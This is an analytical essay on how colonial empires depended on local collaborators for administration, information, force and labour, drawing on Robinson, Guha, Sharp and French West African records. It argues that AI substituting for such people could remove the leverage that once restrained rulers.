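# Empires' dependence on local collaborators, and what AI would remove

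## Ruling large populations with few officials: the background

From the sixteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, a few European states ruled large parts of Asia, Africa and the Americas. Where Europeans did not settle in large numbers, they ruled with very few of their own people. British India is the best-known case. In 1901 the Indian Civil Service, the senior administrators through whom the British Crown governed India, had just over a thousand members, and at any time a fifth of them were ill or on leave. *The Ruling Caste* (Gilmour 2006) puts the population under them at nearly 300 million, in what is now India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Burma, or roughly 350,000 people for each official on duty. According to Ewing's *Administering India*, the service never had more than twelve hundred members. Much of colonial Africa also had few officials relative to its population.

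Outsiders found it hard to believe that so few British people could rule India. Stalin told Ribbentrop, the Nazi foreign minister, it was ridiculous that "a few hundred Englishmen should dominate ...". Thirty years earlier the novelist Leo Tolstoy, in *A Letter to a Hindu*, had asked an Indian editor how thirty thousand "weak and ordinary people" could have subdued two hundred million.

British rule in India looks less mysterious if one counts the army and police as well as the civil service of one thousand. Open's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* gives figures for all Britons in India. In 1805 there were 31,000, of whom 22,000 served in the army and 2,000 in civil government. In 1931 there were 168,000, with 60,000 in the army and police and 4,000 in civil government. Even so, Britons made up well under one in a thousand of the people in India in 1931. Tolstoy's number fits the age of the East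 India Company, the trading company whose conquests he was describing, better than it fits his own. Gandhi, who translated the letter into Gujarati, warned readers that some of its facts were not accurate.

Tolstoy's own answer was that the Indians had "enslaved themselves". They sat in the courts, collected the taxes and, above all, served as soldiers, and if they stopped, he wrote, no one could enslave them. He blamed their compliance on a loss of religious conviction, an explanation that has held up less well than his observation that British rule depended on Indian participation. Gilmour likewise notes that a historian explaining how the administration worked would have to study the hundreds of thousands of Indian subordinates as well as the thousand men at the top. India was not unusual in this. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, a collection of case studies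 from five European empires, quote the historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper, who argue that rulers of empires "could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors" and so depended on the skills, knowledge and authority of the people they had conquered.

### Kinds of empire

An empire is a large state that rules over peoples unlike its own. Crooks and Parsons, in *Empires, bureaucracy and the paradox of power*, write that scholars agree that human groups have persistently built such states, usually by violent conquest, but how the conquerors then governed is a harder question. Burbank and Cooper, in a text on the site Cultura e Libri, distinguish an empire from other large countries by how it treats the people it absorbs. An empire "maintains distinctions and hierarchy as it incorporates new people". In British India, for example, the inhabitants were subjects of the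 Crown but had no vote for the Parliament in London that had final authority over their government. The ruling country of an empire is called the *metropole*, as Britain was for India and France was for Algeria.

In *formal empire* the imperial power claims sovereignty over the territory, as Britain did over India. In *informal empire* it has political influence, sometimes amounting to control, over a country that remains legally independent. The usual example is Argentina, which relied on British capital, markets and expertise in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. *Informal Empire* (Attard 2022) traces the term to the economic historian Charles Fay, who coined it during the Great Depression, when new British tariffs raised the question of what Britain owed to countries such as Argentina that had built their economies around trade with it. John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson made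 the term famous in a 1953 article. The idea had already appeared by 1846, when the British politician Edward Buller told the House of Commons that under free trade foreign nations would become valuable colonies to Britain, without the responsibility of governing them.

Historians have never agreed on what counts as an empire. Andrew Thompson concluded that Britain's informal empire in Argentina was "in essence a myth", though he later allowed that the concept was "still worth debating". Informal empire is still a useful extreme case of dependence on local people, because a power that dominates a country without governing it must leave nearly all the governing to that country's own rulers.

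Within formal empire, historians distinguish *direct rule*, in which the empire's own officials govern down to low levels, from *indirect rule*, in which the empire governs through existing or appointed local rulers. Hyderabad, a large state in south India, shows how indirect rule could come about. Around 1780 its ruler, the Nizam, was fighting Indian rivals and refused to deal with the British unless they provided troops. The British agreed because they wanted a part in the region's politics. Their envoys had to follow Indo-Persian diplomatic custom, and one of them, James Kirkpatrick, married into the local aristocracy and converted to Islam. But the Nizam came to depend on the troops, the British used them to control him, and treaties of 1798 and 1800 formalized Hyderabad's subordination.

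The districts of British India, by contrast, are a standard example of direct rule. LSU Libraries' *Running Your Little Empire* describes district officers as virtual rulers of the several hundred districts into which the British divided the country. Yet each officer had only a few other Europeans, if any, to help him, and otherwise relied on Indian officials and clerks. In practice, direct rule meant that foreigners held posts further down the hierarchy, but not at the bottom. In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011) treat the distinction as a matter of how much authority the stronger party delegates to the weaker, and they apply it to kingdoms and national governments as well as to colonies.

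In a *settler colony*, such as Australia, incomers take the land and form a lasting society of their own. These societies outlasted the end of formal empire after the Second World War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Indigenous peoples still live in settler-colonial states, and some are still struggling to regain control of their traditional territories. Settlers who farm, police and govern for themselves depend much less on the people whose land they took than a district officer depended on his clerks.

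### What local people supplied

Tolstoy's list of services covered courts, taxes and soldiers. A fuller list consists of administration, information, armed force, labour, and acceptance of the ruler's authority.

Colonial administration began with collecting taxes. In India, the British at first took over much of the tax system of the Mughals, the dynasty that had ruled most of the subcontinent before them, and kept its agents. Ralph Austen, a contributor to *Cooperation and Empire*, finds that there was almost no state bureaucracy south of the Sahara before the conquest, so colonial powers there usually had to introduce rural tax collection. In both places, they relied on local people to collect the taxes.

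Officials needed local knowledge before they could govern, because they could not appoint a tax collector without knowing whom people obeyed. In Cameroon, which Germany held from 1884 to 1916, the Germans gave the title *Häuptling*, or chief, to men who had held quite different positions. They knew so little about local politics that they struggled to find suitable candidates, and sometimes had to accept a community's protest that the man they had chosen had no claim to the office. Local intermediaries supplied the knowledge of politics, trade, revenue and custom that the Germans lacked.

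Armed force was largely local as well. Thousands of Indian soldiers served the East India Company. In Africa, British, French and Portuguese administrators relied on "native guards" until the end of colonial rule. These were Africans whom the administrators paid badly and often posted far from home. Their duties ranged from policing to organising forced labour, so some local people supplied the force that made others work. UNESCO's *General History of Africa*, in its volume on 1880 to 1935, lists forced labour, high taxes and the compulsory growing of certain crops among the grievances that Africans of every class held against the colonial system.

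Rulers also worked hard to have their authority accepted, though acceptance is harder to measure than taxes or soldiers. In 1877 the British held an Imperial Assemblage in India, with European and Indian ceremony, to proclaim Queen Victoria Empress and link her to the Mughal throne. They had less to draw on in Iraq after the First World War. In 1921 they made Faisal, a prince from Mecca who had never set foot in Iraq, its first king. They expected his descent from the Prophet to give him religious prestige, and his lack of a following in Iraq to keep him dependent on British advice. A military band played "God Save the King" at his coronation because Iraq had no anthem of its own. The plan worked badly. Faisal discovered how much freedom his position between the British and the Iraqis gave him and used it to increase his power, and the smooth cooperation the British had expected became a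 struggle.

### The word "collaborator"

Robinson, who built a theory of empire on this dependence, called the people who supplied such services collaborators. He may have meant the word neutrally, but many readers cannot take it that way. Bührer and colleagues point out that it reminds French and German readers of those who worked with the Nazi occupiers of Europe. In former colonies it brands people as traitors to the nation, often one that did not exist when they made their choices. The French short form, *collabo*, is used only as an insult. In June 2000 the French deputy Thierry Mariani protested in a written question to the prime minister, *Question écrite n° 48162*, that the president of Algeria had used it of the harkis while on a state visit to France. The harkis were Algerians who had fought on the French side in Algeria's war of independence. In his reply the prime minister condemned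 the massacres of harkis in that war.

The most considered objection to the word "collaboration" came from Adu Boahen, the Ghanaian historian who edited UNESCO's volume on colonial rule. He banned the word, and *Africanising African history* (Schulte Nordholt 2021) shows how closely he reviewed the chapters and how often he made contributors change their terms. Boahen thought "collaboration" derogatory, Eurocentric and inaccurate. During the conquest, from the 1880s to the 1900s, the issue for African rulers was sovereignty, and he held that none of them would compromise on it. Those who sided with Europeans, such as Tofa of Porto Novo in what is now Benin, were allies who judged this the best way to keep their independence, or to win back what they had lost to an African rival.

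This is a persuasive description of kings facing invasion, and a good reason to be cautious about inferring motives from behaviour. It fits a tax clerk of 1930 less well. The clerk had no sovereignty to defend, and UNESCO's own volume describes African aims between the wars, outside North Africa, as making the colonial system less oppressive and finding an accommodation within it.

The alternative terms also have problems. "Intermediary" suits interpreters and chiefs but excludes many other collaborators. Bührer and colleagues prefer "cooperation", which suggests partnership and, as they admit, can make exploitation sound benign. They say even "forced cooperation" is inadequate for slavery. They reserve "collaboration" for the few people who willingly served an empire while knowing that it would destroy the existing order. Their example is Ghulam Husain Khan, an official from a family long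 in Mughal service, who offered his services to the British in the 1770s although he saw how the Company's misgovernment was draining Bengal's wealth.

That usage classifies people by what they knew and intended. Robinson's neutral sense is more useful for asking what rulers needed, because it classifies people by what they did. A collaborator here is a member of a subject society who does work the empire needs, whatever the motive. This includes a king who makes an alliance to save his throne and, uncomfortably, a villager whom guards have marched off to build a road. Calling them collaborators implies no judgement of either.

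### The argument about AI

Machines could now plausibly perform most of the services on the list. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, including much of the desk work of clerks and officials. AI surveillance uses software to identify people and to sift their movements, calls and messages in volumes that no human staff could read. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision once someone has activated them.

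Set beside the colonial record, these technologies suggest a short argument:

1. Colonial empires needed local people to administer, inform, fight, work and obey.
2. The need gave those people *leverage*: they could obtain concessions, because the ruler would lose something if they stopped cooperating.
3. Leverage explains part of the *restraint* that empires showed, restraint being a ruler's taking or harming less than its force would allow, or granting rights it could refuse.
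4. AI and robots could do the same work, which would remove the need and the leverage along with it.
5. Past restraint may therefore not recur under a power that dominates others by means of AI.

An empire that took half of a harvest when it could have taken all of it showed restraint by this low standard, even if its guards extorted and killed people. The argument is only that colonial rule could have been worse, and that the rulers' need for local people is one reason it was not.

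The word "part" in the third step leaves room for a rival explanation, that voters, newspapers and parliaments in the ruling country restrained empires because they believed in rights or were ashamed of cruelty. The more these beliefs explain the restraint, the less it depends on rulers needing clerks and soldiers, provided the beliefs survive in the country that has the AI.

The conclusion does not require annexation either. A state with a decisive lead in AI might prefer to have the benefits of colonies without the labour of governing them, which is what Buller had in mind in 1846. It might still want minerals, markets or military bases from the countries it dominated, and those countries would keep some bargaining power as long as it needed their cooperation to get these.

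## Robinson's theory of collaboration

Ronald Robinson wanted to know "how a handful of European pro-consuls managed to manipulate" the societies of Asia and Africa, and how small groups of nationalists later got them to leave. In his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, he argued that both depended on the local people who worked with the empire. Earlier theorists had looked for the causes of empire in Europe, for example in surplus capital that needed an outlet. Robinson placed much of the cause in the politics of the countries that Europeans entered.

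### Informal control and its limits

The essay grew out of an article he had written nineteen years earlier. Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, argued against the view that mid-Victorian Britain, content with free trade, had lost interest in empire. Between 1841 and 1851, when it was supposedly indifferent, Britain took Hong Kong, New Zealand, Natal, the Gold Coast in West Africa, and Sind and the Punjab in India. British expansion also went beyond the colonies. Even in 1913, less than half of Britain's foreign investment was inside the formal empire. Gallagher and Robinson attributed all this to a single policy of "extending control informally if possible and formally if necessary".

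Whether informal control was possible depended partly on local rulers. Britain had £999 million invested in Latin America by 1913, most of it in countries such as Argentina and Brazil whose governments had gone along with British expansion. The classes there that lived by foreign trade had their own reasons to defend the political conditions it needed, so Britain seldom had to interfere. Elsewhere, loans and trade strained local governments so much that they tended, in Gallagher and Robinson's phrase, to "wear out and even collapse with use", and Britain then had to govern directly or lose what it had gained.

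The 1953 article listed rulers' readiness to collaborate as one factor among several, alongside the value of the territory, the strength of its government and the attitude of rival European powers. The 1972 essay made collaboration the central mechanism of empire. Attard writes that the concept made both formal and informal empire "operational".

### The bargain, step by step

Robinson started from the premise that European governments had great power in total but would commit very little of it to any one colony. Taxpayers at home objected to the cost, and rivals in Europe tied down the troops. With little force on the spot, Europeans had to get most of what they wanted by exchange.

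Europeans could offer a local ruler trade, loans, weapons, soldiers and diplomatic backing, which he could use against his rivals or his own unruly nobles. In return he supplied order, revenue, labour, access to markets and the acquiescence of his people, which Europeans could not easily produce for themselves. This is the *collaborative bargain*, an exchange in which local people give service or obedience and the empire gives pay, protection, status or rights.

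The collaborator also had to keep a bargain with his own society, which Robinson thought was the more important of the two. A king who granted a railway concession had to find the land, satisfy the nobles who lost by it, and answer those who resented the foreigners. If he failed, he lost his following and had nothing to offer the Europeans. If he refused the Europeans, he lost the money and troops that helped him keep that following. Robinson thought the reforming samurai of Japan managed both bargains brilliantly, while the mandarins of China and the pashas of Egypt did not.

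Dependence on local rulers gave Europeans a selfish reason for restraint, because a ruler of whom they demanded too much lost his authority and became useless to them. This gave them reason to protect the ruler's authority, but to protect his subjects only as far as that authority depended on treating them tolerably.

When Europeans pushed too hard, or the local ruler was too weak to begin with, the bargain between them collapsed. The Europeans then had to give up their interests or take over the government. In Robinson's account, annexation was therefore often a sign that influence had failed.

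Under formal rule, empires still depended on collaborators but had more power over them. A governor with a few dozen officials still needed chiefs, clerks and soldiers, but he now controlled offices, land grants, honours and contracts. If one group of collaborators became troublesome, he could drop it and promote its rivals. But every reshuffle created a group with a grievance, and some also weakened the government's hold on the countryside. According to Bührer and colleagues, one of the main causes of decolonisation was that a colonial bureaucracy replaced chiefs from the late nineteenth century, which put the state out of touch with its subjects.

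In Robinson's theory, colonial rule ended when the governor had no more local collaborators to promote. Nationalists gathered the groups that the government had passed over, then drew away those still working for it. This left the empire without partners on terms it was willing to accept, so nationalists could end its rule without defeating its army. India is the largest case, and the loyalty of soldiers became decisive there.

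### Egypt from the loans to 1922

Egypt went through every stage. In the 1870s it was a self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire under a hereditary ruler, the Khedive, who had borrowed heavily in Europe. Britain wanted the loans repaid and the Suez Canal, the short route to India, kept secure, and it hoped to achieve both through the Khedive's own government. When his finances collapsed, Britain and France imposed joint financial control to protect the lenders. The Khedive now had to satisfy foreign creditors at the expense of his own officers and taxpayers, and anti-European feeling grew. In 1881 the army officer Ahmad Urabi led a revolt. In Gallagher and Robinson's account, the Khedive's government could then no longer protect the canal or guarantee repayment of the debt.

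The British invaded Egypt in 1882, intending to restore the Khedive, return the country to informal influence and leave. They could not, because the expedition had so broken the structure of Egyptian government that only British force could make it work again. Britain became responsible for the country's defence, debts and development. Gladstone, the prime minister who had ordered the invasion, remarked gloomily, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government."

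Yet Britain did not annex Egypt. The Khedive kept his throne and Egyptians headed the ministries, with British advisers beside them. Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, directed the administration from 1883 to 1907, though his title was only consul-general. Britain began reshuffling its collaborators early. In January 1884 the prime minister, Sharif Pasha, resigned rather than accept British instructions to abandon the Sudan, and Baring soon found another politician, Nubar Pasha, who would take the post. In 1914, at war with the Ottomans, Britain declared a protectorate and replaced the Khedive with his uncle.

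After the First World War, the British ran short of replacement collaborators in Egypt. In 1919 they deported the nationalist leader Saad Zaghlul, and students, lawyers, railway workers and civil servants went on strike. When another prime minister resigned late in 1921, the British could find no credible successor who would serve under the protectorate. They ended the protectorate in February 1922 and recognised Egypt as independent, but kept their garrison and control over defence, the canal route, the protection of foreigners and the Sudan. Politicians who had refused to serve under the protectorate then took office.

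The Egyptian case fits Robinson's theory closely, as expected, since Egypt was one of the examples he built it from. Egyptian ministers could win concessions by withdrawing their collaboration because Britain needed a government in Cairo. They had far less leverage over the canal, which British troops could hold without them.

### Why conquest needed allies too

Robinson's theory begins with trade and influence. MacDonald, in *Networks of Domination*, argues that military superiority was not enough for conquest either. European armies controlled 40 percent of the world's territory by the First World War, and they did best where they could recruit collaborators inside the target society and exploit divisions among its elites.

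MacDonald's explanation, as a reviewer summarises it in a roundtable on H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, has two parts. Conquerors who already had dense ties with local elites, for instance through trade or diplomacy, could tell which people were worth approaching and work with them. Local elites who had few ties to one another also found it harder to organise a common resistance. Bührer and colleagues point out that in the Spanish conquests in America, for example, the tiny forces of Cortés and Pizarro could never have beaten the Aztec and Inca armies without allies among those empires' local rivals.

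The economic historian David Landes emphasized disparities of power instead. In *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (1981), he treats imperialism as a response to such disparities: wherever a large one exists, somebody will try to exploit it and will find reasons afterwards. To understand when and how far empires spread, one should therefore study the distribution of power before the motives. The two accounts are compatible over much of the record, because a disparity can motivate a conquest and allies can make it feasible.

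MacDonald's and Landes's accounts lead to different conclusions when the disparity of power is extreme. MacDonald's evidence comes from small armies fighting far from home on unfamiliar ground, and local allies made up for all these weaknesses. A conqueror without them would need allies less, and Landes's model would then be the better guide. The wars of the nineteenth century are not enough evidence to determine how large the disparity would have to be.

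### Is it more than a truism?

Bührer and colleagues concede that Robinson's thesis may have been something of a truism, since no government can rule people without help from some of them. They reply that most historians before him had largely ignored that help. This is fair, but it defends the usefulness of Robinson's essay more than its content.

A better defence of Robinson's theory is that it makes two claims that could be false. He held that annexation tends to follow the collapse of bargains with collaborators, and that withdrawal follows the loss of collaborators. His earlier work with Gallagher offers a serious alternative to the first claim. It explained the turn to formal rule in tropical Africa by both the lack of strong local governments to work through and the arrival of rival European powers. If rivals alone could prompt annexation, a failed bargain was not always necessary.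 The first claim also risks becoming circular if the annexation itself is treated as proof that the bargain had failed. The Egyptian case avoids this problem because the revolt came before the invasion.

### Two sides, and mostly their leaders

Robinson wrote as if "Europeans" on one side dealt with "collaborators" on the other. In an earlier chapter, published in 1962, he and Gallagher had classified whole societies. They suggested that those that lived by raiding and plunder would fight the Europeans, while the more urban, commercial and bureaucratic would come to terms. In *African Resistance to the Imposition of Colonialism*, Ross (1979) calls the hypothesis attractive but writes that "it happens not to be true". Ross relies on Terence Ranger, a historian of African revolts, who found that virtually every African state tried at some point to collaborate and that virtually all had something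 they would fight for. Many began by doing one and ended by doing the other.

Individuals were just as hard to classify as collaborators or resisters. Don Pablo Paxbolon, an indigenous leader in sixteenth-century Yucatán, held a Spanish colonial office and captured fugitive Indians beyond the frontier for the authorities, but he also traded contraband with groups the Spanish had not subdued. In modern Maori, *kupapa* means a traitor to one's people, but during New Zealand's nineteenth-century wars it referred to people who stayed neutral. Some helped the Crown when it suited them, and some changed sides.

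The Europeans were not united either. Robinson described settlers and planters as "pre-fabricated collaborators", people who would serve the empire because they came from it. Bührer and colleagues doubt this, citing among other cases Martinique, a French sugar island, during the Napoleonic Wars. The planters there rewarded the governor for ignoring orders from Paris, and would rather have handed the island to the British than see their interests suffer.

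These cases undermine the labels more than the mechanism, since the theory predicts that a man will change sides when the terms change. But they rule out speaking of the leverage of "the Africans" or "the Maori", because each party bargained for itself, and often against its neighbours.

The same point weakens Robinson's focus on elites, since a chief could gain from the bargain while his villagers suffered from it. Bührer and colleagues therefore extend the study to clerks, soldiers, interpreters, teachers and women, including the wives and traders who acted as go-betweens in the early Portuguese empire. A panel of the American Historical Association used Robinson's phrase "bargain of collaboration" to revisit African interpreters, letter writers and "bush lawyers". These people matter more than kings to the question of what machines might replace, because they did most of the state's daily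 work.

### Coercion and patronage

The word "bargain" can mislead, because one side often could not walk away. When cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it by violence. The official record can conceal this, because agents of the empire wanted signed testimonials of consent and frequently extracted them under threat. Bührer and colleagues nevertheless argue that the colonial state was still weak, which left local people room for manoeuvre in all but extreme cases. In their account, cooperation and brute force often went on at the same time but were directed at different classes.

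Western Kenya between 1894 and 1908, a case studied by the historian John Lonsdale, shows most clearly how the mixture could change over time. The British at first had to work in close partnership with African allies. They then became strong enough to choose which allies to support, though they asked for little in return. After a mutiny among their Sudanese troops nearly ended their presence, they came back with heavier demands, above all for labour. Many old allies could not meet these demands and fought. In the last phase the British commanded a growing number of Africans directly. In Ross's summary, African leaders who had once raided others as allies of the British now "coerced their own people, as British subordinates".

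The British needed more collaborators at the end of this period than at the beginning, but each one was in a weaker position. Even when a ruler depends on a class of people, no one member has much power if the ruler can find someone else.

Colin Newbury described this reversal in terms of patronage instead of "collaboration", first in the *Journal of World History* (2000) and then in his book *Patrons, Clients, and Empire*. Patronage is the tie between a powerful person who gives protection and a weaker one who gives service. Europeans often arrived as the clients. At Hyderabad, for instance, the Nizam's court saw the first British envoys as potential clients or at best as auxiliaries. Once Europeans had the upper hand, they took over the patron's place in the existing hierarchy. Chiefs, emirs and sultans accepted their rule for dynastic and economic advantage, and also because they could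 lose their thrones.

Newbury's model usefully combines the reward and the threat in one relationship, and it explains why colonial government could look familiar to the people under it. Bührer and colleagues object that it fits only unequal, pre-modern relationships. It does seem a poor description of a salaried railway clerk in Cairo, who could join a strike with thousands of others.

*Empires in World History*, Burbank and Cooper's comparison of empires since Rome and ancient China, finds this conflict of interest in empires generally. Intermediaries always had purposes of their own, and rulers could never take them for granted. Most empires responded by rewarding them, but some gave high office to slaves or other people cut off from their communities. The Ottoman sultans, for example, took Christian boys from their families and trained them as commanders and administrators. Robinson's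 theory has little place for such servants, who were valuable because they had no following of their own. They are the closest historical parallel to a machine official, though an imperfect one, since the Janissaries, the sultans' slave infantry, eventually became strong enough to depose sultans.

### Dominance without hegemony

The Indian historian Ranajit Guha rejected the picture of bargaining, at least for the mass of the population. He founded Subaltern Studies, a school of history about people below the elites. Attard notes that it began partly as a response to Gallagher and Robinson's influence on histories of Indian nationalism. Their followers at Cambridge had described Indian politics largely as a competition among notables for offices and favours from the British.

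In *Dominance without Hegemony*, Guha divided power into dominance, which consists of coercion and persuasion, and subordination, which consists of collaboration and resistance. Hegemony is dominance in which persuasion outweighs coercion. Guha argued that the British never achieved it in India, where coercion always outweighed persuasion. In his view, historians who explained British rule by Indian collaboration had mistaken one part of subordination for the whole and credited a conquering state with consent it never won.

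Guha's account fits the experience of most Indians better than Robinson's does. A peasant whose landlord had come to terms with the British had made no bargain with anyone, and Robinson's theory includes him mainly as something the landlord delivered. But coercion needs people to carry it out, and in India most of them were Indian, so even on Guha's account the British depended on Indian cooperation. They could do without the peasant's agreement as long as they had the soldier's and the policeman's. If Guha is right, the people who supplied the force held most of the leverage, and machines that could replace them would remove more of it than Robinson's emphasis on elites suggests.

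## When being needed gives bargaining power

Colonial administrators in Africa could not have governed without their native guards, yet they paid them badly. Something can be indispensable and still cheap, as drinking water usually is. A group's bargaining power depends on what the ruler would do if the group stopped work, and on how much that would cost.

### An illustration with invented numbers

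Suppose a group of local people collects the taxes of a province, and this service is worth V to the ruler. If they stop, he can go without it and lose V. He can compel them to resume at a cost K, which covers the guards, the poorer work that unwilling people do and the risk of a revolt. Or he can replace them at a cost S, which covers finding and training outsiders, or buying machines. The most he will concede is the smallest of V, K and S, because any larger demand would cost him more than one of these alternatives.

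Suppose a group's service is worth 100 to a ruler (V), compelling the group to provide it would cost him 60 (K), and replacing the group would cost him 80 (S). The group can get at most 60, because above that the ruler would do better to compel them. If an invention cuts the cost of replacing them to 70, the limit is still 60, because compulsion still costs less. If it cuts that cost to 10, the limit drops to 10, although the service is still worth 100 to him.

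A new technology therefore weakens a group only when it lowers the cost of the ruler's cheapest alternative. While S falls from 80 to 61, the machines improve but workers lose nothing, so an early observer might wrongly conclude that the machines do not matter. AI would be a substitute of this kind if it could do the work cheaply enough. A technology can also lower K without replacing anyone, as a railway does when it brings troops to a rebellious district in a day instead of a month. Where a ruler wants the land but not the people's work, V is close to zero, and so is the people's leverage.

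The model gives only an upper limit, and most groups get less. Refusing to work hurts them too, and a clerk without savings may give in long before the government does. A refusal also hurts the government less when it has time to find replacements. The Egyptian railwaymen who struck in 1919 were hard to replace within a week, but a government can train a new workforce over several years. The model also assumes that the group acts together and that the ruler keeps his word, but in colonies both assumptions often failed.

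### Acting together

A single tax clerk who walks out is easy to replace, but if all of them walk out, nobody is left to train the replacements. So the clerks can use their leverage only by stopping work together, and each must trust the others to hold out.

A ruler can prevent this by favouring some of them. In the illustration, it cost 60 to compel the whole group. Suppose the ruler wins over a fifth of its members for 15, and these people, who know the others and their hiding places, can force the rest back to work for a further 20. Compulsion now costs 35, so the most the ruler will concede to the group falls from 60 to 35. The favoured fifth have good reason to accept the offer, since an equal share of 60 would have given them only 12. Anyone who expects others to accept also has a reason to accept first.

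Empires could often draw on such divisions. The reshuffles of collaborators that Robinson described worked this way. Rulers could also divide people by distance. France recruited soldiers in West Africa and sent them to Syria and Morocco in the 1920s, to Madagascar against a rebellion in 1947, and later to the wars in Indochina and Algeria (Cogneau and Mo 2024, *Enforcing Colonial Rule*). A rifleman from the upper Niger had no relatives in Madagascar, and the rebels there had no obvious way to ally with him.

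### Keeping promises

Suppose the tax collectors go back to work in return for 40 a year. If the cost of compelling them falls to 10 the next year, the ruler has no reason to pay more than 10. People who foresee this will discount his promises and ask for payment in advance, or for something harder to take back than money, such as land, an office or a legal right. Some colonial soldiers won political rights that outlasted the wars in which their rulers needed them.

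The Nizam of Hyderabad's bargain with the British went wrong because he came to depend on their troops and could then no longer hold them to the old terms. This did not require anyone to break a promise.

A ruler's best reason for keeping his word to people is that he will need them again. If he expects to replace them, that reason weakens even before the replacement arrives. If a government thinks machines will collect its taxes in three years, its ten-year promise to its tax collectors is worth little, even if it cannot yet do without them.

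### The theory of withdrawn cooperation

A long tradition of political thought is more hopeful about the power of the ruled. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, asked how one man could tyrannise a million. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that the other eyes that spy for him and hands that strike for him belong to his subjects. He argued that if they stopped supporting the tyrant, he would fall without a fight, like a statue that has lost its pedestal. Protestants printed his essay in the 1570s, after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, to encourage resistance to the French crown.

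La Boétie also explained why tyrants rarely fall this way. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, six thousand under the six hundred, and so on, until almost as many people gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty. The tyrant uses some of his subjects to subdue the others. This is the favoured fifth of the illustration, repeated at every level of society. La Boétie did not reproach nations that had lost their freedom in war, and found their obedience sad but unsurprising, so his scorn does not fully apply to a conquered colony.

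Gandhi applied the thought to India in *Hind Swaraj* (1910), a dialogue between an editor, who speaks for him, and an impatient reader. His reading list on the subject includes six works by Tolstoy, among them *A Letter to a Hindu*. The book grew out of discussions in London in 1909, when young Indian nationalists were turning to terrorism. The editor says, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them." Indian princes had called in the Company's army against one another, and Indian merchants had welcomed its silver. Wealthy Indians still supported British rule because their interests depended on its stability. Gandhi wanted Indians to stop helping the British. Lawyers, for example, should leave the courts and refuse to become judges. In *Gandhi's Hind Swaraj as a Political Manifesto*, Rothermund finds that the text already contains the reasons for Gandhi's later campaign of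 non-cooperation.

Gandhi expected resistance to be dangerous. The editor grants that the British could shatter Indians "at the cannon's mouth", and he requires resisters to have no fear for their property, relatives or lives. In the terms of the illustration, such people raise K, because a government can kill a man who does not fear death but cannot make him work. The difficulty is finding enough of them, since Gandhi asked so much of resisters that he can hardly have expected a majority to join. He also saw that technology could lower K, writing that "but for the railways, the English could not have such a hold".

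Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned these ideas into a general theory. Martin (2013) notes in *The Politics of Gene Sharp* that Sharp moved away from Gandhi by justifying nonviolent action on pragmatic grounds. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argues that a ruler's power has six sources: authority, the number of people who obey and help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, including punishment, because police and soldiers have to agree to inflict it. If enough people refuse to cooperate for long enough, the ruler has no more power than anyone else.

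Sharp held that refusal works only if it is widespread and survives the punishments meant to end it. Subjects without organisations of their own can be "dealt with one by one", and a ruler can usually find a loyal section to use against the rest. The effect also depends on how much the ruler needs the people who refuse. These conditions are nearly the same as those in the illustration, but Sharp said little about what makes a ruler need people less. He wrote that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control, the more assistance it requires, but this can be relied on only where the state needs people to carry out its controls.

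Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a sympathetic critique, makes several of the missing points. Subjects cannot withdraw their consent at will, because status, skill, wages, gender and ethnicity divide them, and because some have received special favours or helped repress others. A company whose workers walk out can usually recruit more. Technology matters too, since a community that can feed and house itself can hold out longer, and telephones help resisters more than television does. Martin nevertheless considers Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than theories that treat capitalism or bureaucracy as self-sustaining systems. This seems right, because Sharp tells people what to do and his conditions are a sensible guide to when it will work.

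Sharp's *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980) holds that when subjects withdraw their help, the ruler weakens "roughly in proportion" to the loss of the sources of power he needs. But a ruler with spare people to call on may lose no power when some subjects refuse to help.

### Soldiers and taxes in French West Africa

French West Africa was a federation of eight colonies with about 13 million people in 1920. The French had few officials there and demanded soldiers and money from the population. Cogneau and Mo compiled district records for six of the colonies between 1919 and 1949. They left out Mauritania and Niger, where many people were nomads and the rules differed.

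Each year the minister of war in Paris decided how many West African soldiers he wanted, and the administration divided the number among the districts roughly in proportion to population. District officials and chiefs listed the men aged about twenty and called them to a medical examination. The army took a limited number of volunteers and drew lots among the other fit men to choose who would serve for three years.

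On average, 19 percent of the listed men stayed away, and as many as 40 percent did in some years and colonies. The doctors passed less than a quarter of those who came. The army still got 99.4 percent of the recruits it asked for. A typical district had about 440 fit men and a quota of under 150, so officials could make up for the missing men by drawing more lots. When a quota rose, the lottery supplied about 86 of every 100 extra recruits.

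Absence helped a young man if he got away with it, though officials automatically conscripted most of those they caught. It gave him no leverage, because the army could replace him very easily. Losing a fifth of the men did not weaken the French in proportion, either. Sharp could fairly reply that the army still had all the recruits it needed, so nobody had cut off a *necessary* source of power. But that makes the size of the spare supply decisive, and we can learn little from the number of people who refuse without knowing it.

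The head tax was a fixed sum for almost every adult and some children, equal to about nine days of an average adult's income. Nobody knows exactly how much was due because the population figures are poor, so Cogneau and Mo reconstructed the number of taxpayers with a demographic model. On their middle assumptions, they estimated that the French collected 85 percent of the tax due, with averages ranging from 66 percent in Dahomey, now Benin, to over 90 percent in three other colonies. The figures are rough, and some exceed 100 percent, either through error or because officials demanded too much. In the October 2025 version, Cogneau and Mo put compliance at about 80 percent.

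Taxpayers had more effect than conscripts, though only when they protested together. The average chance of a tax-related conflict in a district was 8 percent, and a 10 percent rise in the tax raised it by about one percentage point. Many tax increases were much larger than 10 percent. The tax rose steeply from 1926, and by 1933, during the Great Depression, more than a fifth of districts had tax protests. Payment also fell, most of all in Dahomey. The French then stopped raising the tax almost everywhere for about three years. They also tended to raise it more slowly in districts where it was already high.

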